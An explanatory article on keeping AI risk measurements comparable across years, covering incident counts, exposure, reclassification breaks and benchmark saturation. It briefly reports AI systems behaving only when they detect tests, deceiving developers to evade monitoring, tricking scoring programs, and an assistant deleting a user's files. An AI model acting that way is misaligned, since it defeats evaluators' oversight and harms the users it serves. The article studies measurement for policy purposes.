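# Making AI risk measurements comparable from year to year so that policy effects can be detected

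## What it takes to compare AI risk between years

AI risk measurement is the attempt to quantify the harm that artificial intelligence causes or could cause. Governments, research institutes and companies regularly publish counts of incidents in which AI systems hurt people, scores of AI models on tests of dangerous skills, surveys of experts, and ratings of how carefully companies manage their products. Measurements of the same quantity at successive dates form a series, which people use to learn whether AI is getting more dangerous and whether laws and safety programmes are helping. Both uses require figures that are comparable from one year to the next.

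A much-quoted series of yearly counts comes from the AI Incident Database, an open collection of cases that went online in 2020. An incident usually means an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm, but this database also includes near misses. *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), gives the count as 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%.

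Part of the 2025 rise may come from how incidents are counted, though AI may also have become more dangerous. Human editors decide which submissions qualify, and their sources lean towards English-language media. McGregor (2026), the database's founder, wrote in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that the project still "constantly refines" its inclusion criteria. Atherton (2025) noted that some of the incidents logged from August to October 2025 had surfaced late or had waited a long time for processing.

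Counts for past years keep rising as incidents are added late. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2024) gave 123 incidents for 2023. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025) gave 233 for 2024 and called this an increase of 56.4%, which implies that the 2023 count had grown to about 149. Comparing the two figures as first published gives a rise of 89%. The 2026 edition again uses 233 for 2024, so its 55% increase seems to compare two first-published counts, whereas the 56.4% compared a first-published count with one that had had an extra year to grow. Growth may therefore have slowed from 89% to 55%, even though the published rates (56.4%, then 55%) look steady.

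People also used AI more. To get a rate, statisticians divide the number of incidents by the exposure, which is the amount of use in which harm could have occurred. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026), in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, cite figures from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, showing that 8.7% of firms used AI in 2023 and 20.2% in 2025. Adoption therefore grew by a factor of 2.3, while the incident count grew by a factor of about 2.4. Firms' adoption is a poor measure of exposure because surveys of firms miss users such as the romance scammers who impersonated a Chinese actor with deepfake videos in 2025. Still, a count can clearly rise steeply while the rate stays nearly flat.

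Chance explains only a little of the jump of 129 incidents. If incidents happened independently and at a steady rate, a yearly count near 233 would typically differ from its average by only about 15, the square root of the count. Real incidents come in clusters, though, so counts can vary more than that. After the fabric retailer Joann filed for bankruptcy in January 2025, scammers launched a wave of fake Joann websites, which an editor could log as one incident or as dozens.

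Other instruments offer limited help. The OECD's automated monitor, which collects incidents from news in many languages, found 435 in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database holds for all of 2025. Stanford HAI notes that both series rise sharply, but both depend heavily on the news, so a surge of press interest in AI would raise them together. A survey of business leaders by the AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey avoids this problem. In it, the share of organisations reporting any AI incident was 8% in both years, but among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The survey did not cover China.

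Showing that the harm itself changed does not show that a policy caused the change. A policy's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it (the counterfactual), which nobody can observe directly. If incidents fall in the year after a new law, they might have fallen anyway because developers fixed a common fault. A law can also work while incidents rise, if they would have risen faster without it.

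### Risk and its proxies

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue et al., 2025), a research agenda from an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from companies, universities and governments, defines the aim of risk assessment in these terms. The simplest way to combine likelihood and severity is to multiply them. A harm of $10 million with a one-in-ten chance each year and a harm of $10 billion with a one-in-ten-thousand chance both come to an expected loss of $1 million a year. But ten years of records will probably contain the smaller harm at least once and will almost certainly not contain the larger one.

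For AI, both likelihood and severity are hard to estimate because there is little historical evidence, the systems change quickly, and their behaviour in tests does not always predict their behaviour in use. Régis and colleagues use the term "uncertainty" rather than "risk" when nobody can reliably estimate the likelihood or the severity. In their example, we may know that AI can help with certain hacking tasks and still have no idea how much more frequent or damaging cyberattacks across an economy will become.

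The published series measure proxies, which are easier to observe than risk and should move with it. Counts of past harm are the most direct proxy, but they miss unreported harm and any catastrophe that has not happened yet. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that its incident count relies on public media reports and is probably too low.

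Tests of what models can do give earlier warning. Developers and regulators use the scores as key risk indicators, which are measurable quantities that provide indirect evidence of a risk and can trigger action when they cross a threshold. But a score can miss the marginal risk, which is the risk a system adds beyond what would exist without it. For example, a model may answer questions about pathogens like an expert and still add little risk if the main obstacle is obtaining materials. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found it difficult to say how much such material barriers still hinder attackers.

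Expert estimates can also cover events that have no record and no good test. But experts work from the same thin evidence as everyone else, and their average may change only because different experts answered. Song and colleagues describe a range of opinions on whether humanity will lose control of advanced AI within several years, from those who find it implausible to those who find it likely.

Scores for company practice track what developers do to prevent harm, but they may not show whether those efforts work. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose, averaged 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. In the same year that disclosure fell, the share of businesses with no responsible-AI policy dropped from 24% to 11%, according to the AI Index survey. These two changes don't show whether risk rose or fell.

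### Reproduction, replication and validity

Reproducing a result means running the same analysis on the same data and getting the same number. For the incident count, this requires recounting the incidents in the copy of the database that Stanford HAI used, because the live database has changed since then.

A measurement is replicable if another team, or the same team a year later, can apply the same procedure to new data, so that differences in the result reflect the thing measured. For example, a second team of editors might search the news of 2025 from scratch, or the same editors might move on to 2026. Comparison between years depends on replication, whereas reproduction catches errors in arithmetic and code. Replications should not be expected to agree exactly. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than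 750 incidents and finds that some kinds have no obvious place in an index, and that some uncertainty about cause, severity and extent of harm is unavoidable.

Validity is how well a measurement captures what it claims to capture. Song and colleagues distinguish three forms. Internal validity means that a test measures real ability rather than test-taking tricks. External validity means that the result carries over to real use. Construct validity means that a test of something abstract, such as deception, actually measures it. They judged that existing benchmarks (standardised tests) and audits are often weak on all three.

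A measurement can be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. A model that recognises when it is being tested, and behaves well only then, would pass whenever and wherever it was tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar real case. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested a Claude 4.6 model from the developer Anthropic and noticed that the model often remarked on being tested. Apollo concluded that its tests could not give reliable evidence that the model was aligned, meaning roughly that it behaves as its developers intend.

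Errors of this kind distort comparisons between years when they change over time. If the AI Incident Database caught one harm in ten every year, its counts would be a tenth of the true number, but its trend would be right. If that share rose from 10% to 15.5%, the count would rise by 55% with no change in harm. Test recognition is changing in this way. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that between early 2025 and early 2026 it became more common for models to tell a test from real use. Safety scores that improve over such a period could reflect safer models or models that are better at spotting tests.

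Song and colleagues made better metrology, the science of measurement, a research priority so that measurements of AI risk become "precise and repeatable". They judged that current approaches generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. One gain would be smaller safety margins. If a test score can be wrong by 20 points, a cautious regulator has to set the threshold 20 points below the dangerous level, and will stop some harmless systems. Another gain they name is more reliable comparison across AI systems. Comparison across years also requires the method to stay the same while everything around it changes.

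The 2026 edition of the Consensus has no separate section on metrology, but it calls for better documented and more reproducible benchmarks. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues also list what a test report should record: the system version, the environment, the task, how the testers drew out the system's abilities, what counted as success, and the assumptions that link the behaviour to a risk. A second team would need nearly the same information to repeat the test a year later, which makes the newer text more usable than the older one in that respect.

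### Why AI is a hard case

AI changes much more from year to year than cars, drivers or roads do. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that in the year to early 2026, the coding tasks that AI agents could reliably complete grew from ones that would take a human programmer under ten minutes to ones that would take about half an hour. Much of the progress came from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, and from giving models more computing power while they work. Test results also depend on the scaffold, which is the software around the model, including its prompts, its tools and the loop that lets it act. Two teams using different scaffolds can therefore get different results from the same model.

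Tests also become saturated, meaning that nearly all the best models pass them and the results no longer distinguish between those models. Researchers then switch to a harder test, which ends the old series of results. Testers may be unable to run last year's model on this year's test, because developers withdraw old models from their services. Models with open weights are an exception, since anyone can download and keep them.

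Rankings with the same name are not always comparable between years. A leaderboard from the company Vectara tracks how often models invent facts when they summarise documents. The top models had error rates of 1.3% to 2.9% in the 2025 AI Index and 1.8% to 5.4% in the 2026 edition. Stanford HAI notes that the later results cover a different set of models, so the increase does not necessarily mean that models got worse at summarising.

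Threats change too, sometimes at the same time as the tools for finding them. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report that new AI models abruptly raised the number of real-world vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. The software probably had these flaws already, and the new models were better at finding them. But attackers can use the same models, so the risk may have risen even if the number of flaws did not.

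The bodies that assess AI risk also change what they assess. The *International AI Safety Report* appeared in January 2025 and again in February 2026. The second edition narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright because other bodies cover them. The decision was sensible, but it created a series break, which is a point at which the definition, data source or method changes, so that figures before and after it are not directly comparable. Any difference in the number of risks each edition covers would mostly reflect the change in scope rather than a change in AI.

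### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers face what Bengio, Clare and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", because AI systems develop faster than evidence about their effects arrives. A government that acts early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious damage.

Régis and colleagues propose that governments rely less on predictions and more on resilience, by reducing vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm can spread, and keeping the capacity to adapt. A wrong estimate would then do less harm. Governments would still need measurement, because they will want to know whether their spending made them more resilient, and that again requires comparing years.

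In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) accept a broad range of evidence, including simulations and historical cases, because they think AI still lacks a rigorous science of evaluation. They also recommend policies that generate evidence, which California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is meant to do. The law lets companies design their own risk management but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, and it empowers public bodies to check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study led by Scott Singer for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents the law as a way to ease the dilemma by informing later policy.

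Bommasani and colleagues want lawmakers to be able to revise or replace the metrics that trigger regulation as the technology changes. This is sound for regulation, since a threshold that no longer tracks danger is useless, but each replacement breaks the series and makes years harder to compare. Linking can repair some of the damage by measuring some of the same things with both the old and new versions for a time, then using the overlap to join the two. Another protection is a frozen core, a part of the assessment that stays identical in every edition while the rest adapts. Both methods cost money and have to be decided on before the old version disappears.

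Timing matters even more for the baseline, which is the year, system or condition that later measurements are compared against. Nobody can test a model after its developer has withdrawn it, or reliably survey companies about what they believed two years ago. A government that starts measuring only once its law is in force has to reconstruct earlier conditions from whatever records other people kept.

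## Counting AI incidents: definitions, reporting and exposure

A yearly incident count is the product of four quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × harms per unit of exposure × share reported × share classified as incidents

Exposure measures how much people use AI. Only the harm rate, the number of harms per unit of exposure, measures how dangerous that use is. The share reported is the fraction of harms that reach the source used by the people counting incidents, usually the news. The share classified is the fraction of those reports that they accept as incidents.

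Suppose people use an AI service 100 million times in a year and one use in 10,000 does harm, for a total of 10,000 harms. If newspapers report 1% of these and an incident database's editors accept half of the reports, the database gains 50 records. A count of 100 the next year could result from twice as much use, twice the harm rate, twice the press coverage or more lenient editors. Changes in these factors multiply, so if use and press coverage each grow by half, the count rises by a factor of 2.25 while the harm rate stays the same.

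Real databases also contain duplicates and records that involve no harm. Both inflate the count, as lenient editing does, so they should be counted in the share classified, which can therefore exceed 100%.

To find the trend in the harm rate, researchers have to hold the other three quantities constant or measure how they changed. Classification is the easiest to control because the people who run the database decide it.

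### What counts as an incident

The OECD published its definitions in 2024. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, drew on a review of more than 30 standards, laws and other frameworks. They define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of AI systems "directly or indirectly leads to" any of these harms:

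- injury or harm to the health of people
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The definition of an AI hazard is almost the same as that of an AI incident, except that the AI system "could plausibly lead to" an incident. Near misses count as hazards. The categories are broad: psychological harm counts as harm to health, damage to a company's reputation counts as harm to property, and training a model on copyrighted material can be an incident before anyone has used the model.

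The wording of a definition can decide whether an event counts as an incident or a hazard. In a case from November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which applies these definitions to the news, recorded that Anthropic's assistant Claude had deleted a year's worth of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, after he asked it for a routine edit. The files later turned out to be recoverable. The monitor classed the event as an incident because, according to its AI-written explanation, harm to property had already happened. But Baude seems to have lost little, so one could just as well call it a near miss. If the OECD's definition required "lasting harm", the event would be a hazard.

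The newest 20 records on the monitor on 10 November 2026 were 13 incidents and 7 hazards. Requiring lasting harm would remove Baude's notes from the incidents, and perhaps also the case of a Sydney teenager who used ChatGPT to plan a terrorist attack that never took place. Removing both would reduce the number of incidents from 13 to 11, or by 15%. Twenty records are a small sample, but a drop of that size caused by adding the word "lasting" to the definition could easily be mistaken for a year's progress.

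The combined total of incidents and hazards, which the monitor displays most prominently, would stay the same. But that total can rise because people are worrying more in public. The same 20 records include a German official's forecast of job losses over the next 15 years and Norway's restrictions on new data centres.

Laws that require companies to report incidents set much higher thresholds. Perset and Aranda also define a "serious AI incident", in line with the draft of the EU's AI Act. The final Act's definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to property or the environment. It also covers any infringement, serious or not, of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The duty to report falls mainly on providers of high-risk systems and of the most capable general-purpose models.

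California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which are those trained with the most computing power. They must report a "critical safety incident", which the law defines as one of four things:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where catastrophic means roughly more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
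- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The table applies the three definitions to two events from the monitor and one invented event, assuming that each law covered the place and company involved.

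| Event | OECD | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude deletes a professor's notes, which turn out to be recoverable | Incident | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| An OpenAI agent breaches an Australian health department website | Incident | Reportable if it infringed fundamental-rights obligations or seriously and irreversibly disrupted infrastructure | Probably not reportable |
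| A frontier model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, with no harm so far | Hazard | Not reportable | Reportable if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |

California's definition is narrower than the OECD's in most respects, but it includes some events that have harmed nobody. California's count could stay at zero in a year when the OECD adds thousands of records, and the two counts would still be consistent.

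A shared reporting form would make such counts easier to reconcile. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, collected 88 criteria from four existing systems and reduced them to 29, seven of them mandatory. They urge countries to align their reporting before their schemes start, because aligning it later would be costly and inefficient. With common fields for severity and type of harm, an analyst could apply one country's reporting threshold to another country's reports. This works only if the reports were collected under the broader threshold, because a regulator that receives reports only of deaths cannot work out how many lesser harms there were.

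### From news story to record

The monitor is mostly automatic, which makes it possible to see exactly where its share classified comes from. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes these steps:

1. Event Registry, a news intelligence platform, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". The monitor retrieves the events with AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day.
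2. GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI, filters out events that seem irrelevant, using their summaries. The larger GPT-4o then sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The same two models sort the individual articles, this time using the text of each article. The event takes the most common label. If it began as an incident but two of its three articles come out as hazards, it becomes a hazard. If no article qualifies, the event drops out.
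4. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the type of harm, severity and country. It uses three articles from prominent outlets.
5. Software finds the ten existing records whose summaries are most similar, and o3-mini assesses whether the new event belongs with any of them. If it does not, the monitor creates a new record.

About 10 incidents or hazards a day remain at the end. The OECD's page also gives an average of 30 a day, but that would be about 900 a month, about twice the 435 the monitor recorded in January 2026.

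Because only about one event in a hundred is accepted, small sorting errors have a large effect on the count. If the models wrongly accepted 0.2% of the 990 events they should reject each day, the monitor would gain two false records a day and its count would rise by 20%. A replacement model could be more accurate on almost any general test and still shift the series by that much.

The monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles will probably become a separate event. For example, a record dated 10 November 2026 covers Australia's plan for an AI regulator after a June breach of the health department website. Another from the same week describes pupils cheating with smart glasses in 2023. The date of a record is therefore the date of the coverage, and one harm can produce several records as news outlets report its discovery, the inquiry, the lawsuit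 and the sentence. As courts and regulators work through older cases, the count could keep rising even in a year with fewer new harms.

Grouping can also hide harms. The record in the OECD's *AI-Driven Cyber Attacks Surge Globally, Increasing Harm to Organizations* (2026) covers a statistic that organisations faced 1,968 cyberattacks a week in 2025, 70% more than in 2023. This whole year of attacks gets one record, the same as Baude's lecture notes, because the monitor counts news events, and the number of harms behind each event varies enormously.

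Some of the classification also looks inconsistent. One summary describes hackers in Hyderabad using AI agents, "resulting in significant financial fraud", but the explanation below it classifies the event as a hazard because no harm has occurred yet. The explanations also include two classes, "Complementary Information" and "Beneficial Use", that are missing from the methodology page. The OECD seems to have added them without documenting when. The change probably lowered the incident count, because a story about the response to an old incident might previously have been counted as an incident and would now go into a separate class.

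### The break of November 2024

In November 2024, the OECD switched from older machine-learning techniques to language models for classifying events. The switch breaks the series in the middle of the period that people most want to compare, from before ChatGPT to now.

To make its incident counts comparable over time, the OECD is re-annotating older records with the new method, which should remove those that the language models would have rejected. But the OECD describes the work as covering incidents and hazards that it had already collected. If so, harms that the old classifier wrongly discarded will stay missing, so counts for the early years will be too low and growth since then will look too steep. Running the new pipeline on every AI-related event in the news archive, including those the old classifier rejected, would avoid this. Until the re-annotation is finished, the figure for 2022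 also depends on when someone downloads it.

Another break is close or may already have happened, because OpenAI is retiring all three models that the monitor's methodology page still names. *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retired models, scheduled o3-mini's shutdown for 23 October 2026, and OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for ordinary customers on 14 January 2027. The monitor processes its data on Microsoft's cloud. If it also gets its models there, Microsoft's earlier dates apply, which were 2 August for o3-mini and 1 October for the other two. The OECD may have arranged longer access, which OpenAI sometimes allows, or it may have switched models and not yet updated the page.

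Losing o3-mini could make incident counts less comparable from year to year, because its successor may merge similar events more readily, which would lower the count, or less readily, which would raise it. An open-weight model would be safer for this work, since the OECD could keep a copy and run it unchanged indefinitely. The model would become outdated, but using the same one every year would make the counts easier to compare.

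### Double coding

Health statisticians have dealt with breaks like this for decades. They assign causes to deaths using the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which has been revised roughly every ten years since 1900. In 1999, the United States switched from the ninth revision (ICD-9) to the tenth (ICD-10) for classifying deaths. ICD-10 had about 8,000 categories, up from about 5,000 in ICD-9, and it changed some of the rules for choosing the underlying cause when a death certificate lists several conditions. Many deaths in 1999 were therefore assigned to a different category than they would have been in 1998.

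To measure the effect, Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, went back to deaths from 1996, which already had ICD-9 codes, and classified them again under ICD-10. Classifying the same cases under both schemes is called double coding. Their sample contained 1,852,671 deaths, or 80% of the year's total. As the deaths were the same, any difference between the two results had to come from the classification. For each cause, they calculated:

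comparability ratio = deaths assigned to the cause under ICD-10 ÷ deaths assigned to it under ICD-9

Under ICD-9, 17,791 of the deaths were classified as septicaemia, a bloodstream infection, compared with 21,258 under ICD-10, a ratio of 1.19. One likely reason is that ICD-10 moved septic shock into this category from a group of ill-defined conditions. For viral hepatitis, the number fell from 1,346 to 1,123, a ratio of 0.83. The ratio for influenza and pneumonia was about 0.70, because the new rules more often treat pneumonia as a consequence of another illness. The ratio for heart disease was close to 1, at 0.986, but the difference still amounted to 8,841 deaths.

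To compare figures across the break, a statistician multiplies the older figure by the ratio. The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratios for 113 Selected Causes of Death* uses the state's 317 septicaemia deaths in 1998 as an example. Multiplying by 1.19 gives 377. If Wisconsin had recorded 377 such deaths in 1999, the published figures would have shown a 19% rise due entirely to the new codes.

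The method has limits that would also apply to AI. A ratio of 1.00 can hide large movements into and out of a category that cancel out. The American sample also left out most of the certificates that the coding software had rejected, more than 450,000 at first, because there had not been time to code them by hand. These were often the difficult cases. A study of an incident database that left out such cases would miss the events on which two schemes are likely to disagree.

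A single ratio may also not suit every group. The CDC, the US public health agency, cautions against applying the national ratios to people of a particular age, race or sex, because the mix of causes differs between groups. The mix of AI incidents changes from year to year, which can change the overall ratio. Suppose a new sorting method finds 40% more deepfake incidents than the old one and the same number of vehicle accidents. The overall ratio is 1.20 in a year when each makes up half of the old count, and 1.32 in a year when deepfakes make up 80%. A separate ratio for each type of harm would largely solve this, as long as each type has enough records.

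Double coding would be easy for the OECD's monitor, because software could run both versions of the pipeline on a full year of AI news, or about 365,000 events at 1,000 a day. Re-annotating every past year is better still, because it needs no ratio and works even when the mix of events changes. However, it requires the original articles and overwrites the old figures unless someone keeps a copy. Re-annotation would be too expensive for databases with human editors, but those editors could double-code a random sample of a few hundred reports whenever the criteria change.

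Until GPT-4o is retired, the OECD can classify the same events with both GPT-4o and its successor. After January 2027, it may only be able to compare the successor's labels with GPT-4o's existing labels. That comparison would still work for events already classified, if the OECD has kept a record of those GPT-4o rejected as well as those it accepted, but not for any earlier year that had not been re-annotated by then.

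### How much harm gets reported

Double coding corrects the share classified. It cannot recover harms that never reached the news.

The AI Incident Database took in fewer reports in 2022. In *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024) attribute this to a limitation in data collection rather than a real fall in incidents, and they warn that the total number of incidents cannot be extrapolated from the database. A later growth figure starts from that low year. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents in the database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the total for 2024.

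Growth of 50% a year multiplies the count by 2.25 over two years. If the database missed a third of the incidents it would normally have taken in during 2022 (an invented figure, since nobody has published the real one), the corrected count would have grown by a factor of 1.5, or about 22% a year. The rise after 2023 doesn't depend on that low start, but it is understated because editors keep adding incidents to past years, which means the newest year is always the least complete.

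Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) run an AI Incident Tracker, which uses a language model to sort the database's reports by type of risk and severity of harm. This makes the classification more uniform, but any incident missing from the database is also missing from the tracker, so agreement between the two is not evidence that either shows the trend correctly.

The OECD tries to correct for press attention by dividing its incident count by the number of all AI news events. In a conference talk, the OECD (2026) reported that the count was rising while this ratio stayed stable. By November 2026, the OECD noted on the monitor's front page that incidents had fallen as a share of AI news. The correction works well if newspapers run twice as many AI stories of every kind, because the ratio does not change. But the ratio shows the trend in the harm rate only if AI news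 grows in proportion to both exposure and press attention. A boom in AI shares, for example, would add financial stories and lower the ratio even if the harm rate stayed the same.

Much the same applies to comparisons between types of harm. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* divides the monitor's records into 14 themes, such as child safety, privacy and cyberattacks, and finds that some take up a growing share of the coverage, some come and go, and others decline. Because these trends are in shares, a theme can decline while its number of records grows. If the total triples and a theme's share halves, the theme still has 50% more records than before.

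Capture–recapture is a statistical method that estimates how many incidents a list misses by comparing it with a second list made independently. Suppose one database has 300 incidents, another has 200, and 100 appear in both. The first database contains half of the second one's incidents. If it also contains half of all incidents, there were about 600. Repeating this each year would show whether the share of incidents reported was changing. For AI incidents the estimate would be too low, because both databases rely on the press and tend to include the same prominent stories. The comparison would still show how completely each database covers the harms that make the news.

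Counting harms that the news doesn't report requires other sources, such as hospital records, insurance claims, court files or surveys of victims. The OECD plans to add court rulings, regulators' decisions and submissions from the public to its monitor. These additions will improve coverage but also raise the count, as will laws that require companies to report incidents. If the OECD labels each record with its source, analysts can keep a news-only series alongside the fuller one.

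### The missing denominator

Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls the lack of exposure data the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. He argues that more use, more danger and better reporting each call for a different policy, but nobody can distinguish them using only an incident count.

He treats self-driving cars as an exception. In the United States, companies must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, and there are records of how far the vehicles drive. Regulators can therefore calculate crashes per million miles and compare companies, places and years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet has 40 crashes in 20 million miles one year and 60 crashes in 50 million miles the next. The count rises by 50%, but the rate falls by 40%, from 2.0 to 1.2 crashes per million miles. A database of news stories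 would show only the increase, because it would not include the miles driven. A fleet that moves from quiet suburbs to a city centre may crash more often per mile with the same software, but analysts can allow for this if the records show where the cars drove.

Few other uses of AI have anything like a mileage record. For deepfakes, the denominator could be the number of synthetic files people make, the number of people who see them, or the number of situations in which a deepfake could do damage, but nobody records any of these. In hiring, the denominator should be the number of decisions that AI influences, which employers do not have to disclose. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but that figure counts companies, not decisions. Adoption figures also stop growing once nearly every large company uses such software, even if the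 software goes on to influence more decisions.

Medicine has better records, but choosing a denominator for incident rates is harder. Santoro describes three options: every output of an AI system, every decision in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, and every patient encounter in which an AI system is active. A single hospital stay can generate hundreds of outputs that no clinician sees.

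The choice of denominator can reverse a trend. In a hypothetical hospital, harms rise from 12 in the first year to 18 in the second. Annual AI outputs rise from 1 million to 3 million because the hospital has switched on automatic monitoring in every ward, but AI-assisted decisions rise only from 50,000 to 60,000. Harms per million outputs therefore halve, from 12 to 6, while harms per 100,000 decisions rise by a quarter, from 24 to 30.

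Decisions seem the best measure of exposure here, since they are where AI can change a patient's care. Most electronic health records do not yet flag them, but Santoro thinks better logging could fix this. He also wants rates broken down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care. He notes that even a well-measured rate cannot show that AI caused the harms. Showing that would require a comparison with patients treated without AI.

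The AI Incident Database, MIT's FutureTech group and Arcadia Impact are working on a less demanding approach, and Santoro advises the project. They aim to classify each type of incident as rare, rapidly expanding or endemic by estimating factors such as the rate of harm and the scale of deployment. Rough estimates may be good enough for this classification, but they would not be good enough to detect the effect of a policy that cut the harm rate by a tenth.

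### Working through the OECD's figures

The OECD monitor's monthly average rose from 92 incidents and hazards in 2022 to 324 in 2025, a factor of 3.5. The 2025 figure is close to the average of about 330 a month given in the Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. The change in the harm rate is 3.5 divided by the growth in exposure, in the share reported and in the share classified. Nobody has measured these, so the table uses assumed values for exposure and reporting and a constant share classified.

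| Change in harm rate, 2022 to 2025 | Exposure doubled | Exposure tripled |
|---|---|---|
| Share reported unchanged | +76% | +17% |
| Share reported up by half | +17% | −22% |
| Share reported doubled | −12% | −41% |

A 3.5-fold rise in the published incident count could reflect either a rise or a fall in the harm rate. If exposure doubled and the share of incidents reported rose by half, those two changes account for a factor of 3, and the harm rate rose by 17%. If exposure tripled instead, they account for a factor of 4.5, and the harm rate fell by 22%.

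Both assumptions about exposure are plausible. Firms' adoption of AI more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, and firms that already used it probably used it more. A tripling is surely too low for chatbots, since ChatGPT only came out in November 2022, but probably too high for older systems, such as the algorithms that recommend videos. Separate calculations for each kind of AI would be more informative than a single total, which mixes technologies that barely existed in 2022 with others that were already widely used.

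The assumption that classification stayed the same is also doubtful, because the method changed in November 2024, between the periods covered by the two averages. Suppose the 2022 figure still reflects the old method, and the new one finds 19% more incidents in the same news, the same shift as for septicaemia. Multiplying 92 by 1.19 gives about 110 incidents a month for 2022, which lowers the growth factor from 3.5 to 2.9. With exposure doubled and reporting up by half, the harm rate then falls by about 2% instead of rising by 17%.

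## Repeating tests on AI models when the tests wear out

AI improves so quickly that many tests of AI models stop being informative within a few years, and replacing a test breaks the series. Until then, tests seem much easier to repeat than incident counts, which depend on what newspapers choose to cover. Testers can put the same questions to a new model a year later and score the answers with the same software.

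### Why an unchanged test stops working

Once a test is saturated, further progress barely shows in the scores. Suppose last year's best model answered 120 of 200 questions correctly and this year's answers 196. Next year's model can answer at most four more, however good it is. Scores will level off, and a government that passed an AI law in the meantime could wrongly attribute this to the law.

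Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 benchmarks that major developers cite in their technical reports. They described each benchmark by 14 properties, covering its tasks, data and format, and tested five hypotheses about what makes a benchmark saturate. Nearly half were already saturated, and older benchmarks were saturated more often than newer ones. Benchmarks built by experts lasted longer than crowdsourced ones. Keeping the test data private made no difference, which suggests that most tests wear out because models really get better at the tasks. However, the benchmarks that developers choose to report may not be typical.

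Leaked answers are a separate problem. Developers train models on text from the internet, so a published test can end up in the training data along with its solutions, and a model may then recall an answer that it could not have worked out. The score rises and the ability does not. (Developers can also train for a test deliberately, which is a matter of incentives.)

Many tests also contain tasks with a wrong answer in the key, confusing instructions or a scoring program that a model can trick. These faults hardly matter while models fail most of the test, but they matter a lot when scores approach the maximum. If the key is wrong for 6 of 200 questions, a model that answers every question correctly scores 97%, and a model that scores 99% probably had access to the key. The faults should be fixed, but fixing them changes the test, so scores from before and after may not be comparable.

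### The reading scores of 1986

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of pupils across the United States, ran into the opposite problem in 1986. Its results suggested that reading ability among 9- and 17-year-olds had fallen much further since 1984 than anyone thought plausible in two years.

*The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Beaton and Zwick, 1990) traced much of the fall to the test itself. The testers had reused reading questions from 1984 but changed their order, their timing and the other material in the booklets. In 1988, NAEP measured the effect by giving the old and new arrangements to separate, randomly chosen groups of pupils. Since the groups were alike, any difference between their scores had to come from the arrangement. Beaton afterwards advised against changing the measure when measuring change, and this became a rule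 in the field. NAEP went on to run a long-term trend assessment with largely fixed material, which serves as a frozen core, alongside a main assessment that follows what schools teach.

AI testers can't follow the rule exactly. Reading ability changes slowly from one cohort of pupils to the next, so a question that suited pupils in 1984 still suits pupils years later. AI models improve so quickly that every 2023 model would have failed the tasks that distinguish the best models of 2026, and the tasks that distinguished the 2023 models are now trivial. Testers therefore have to add new tasks and find out whether they measure the same thing as the old ones.

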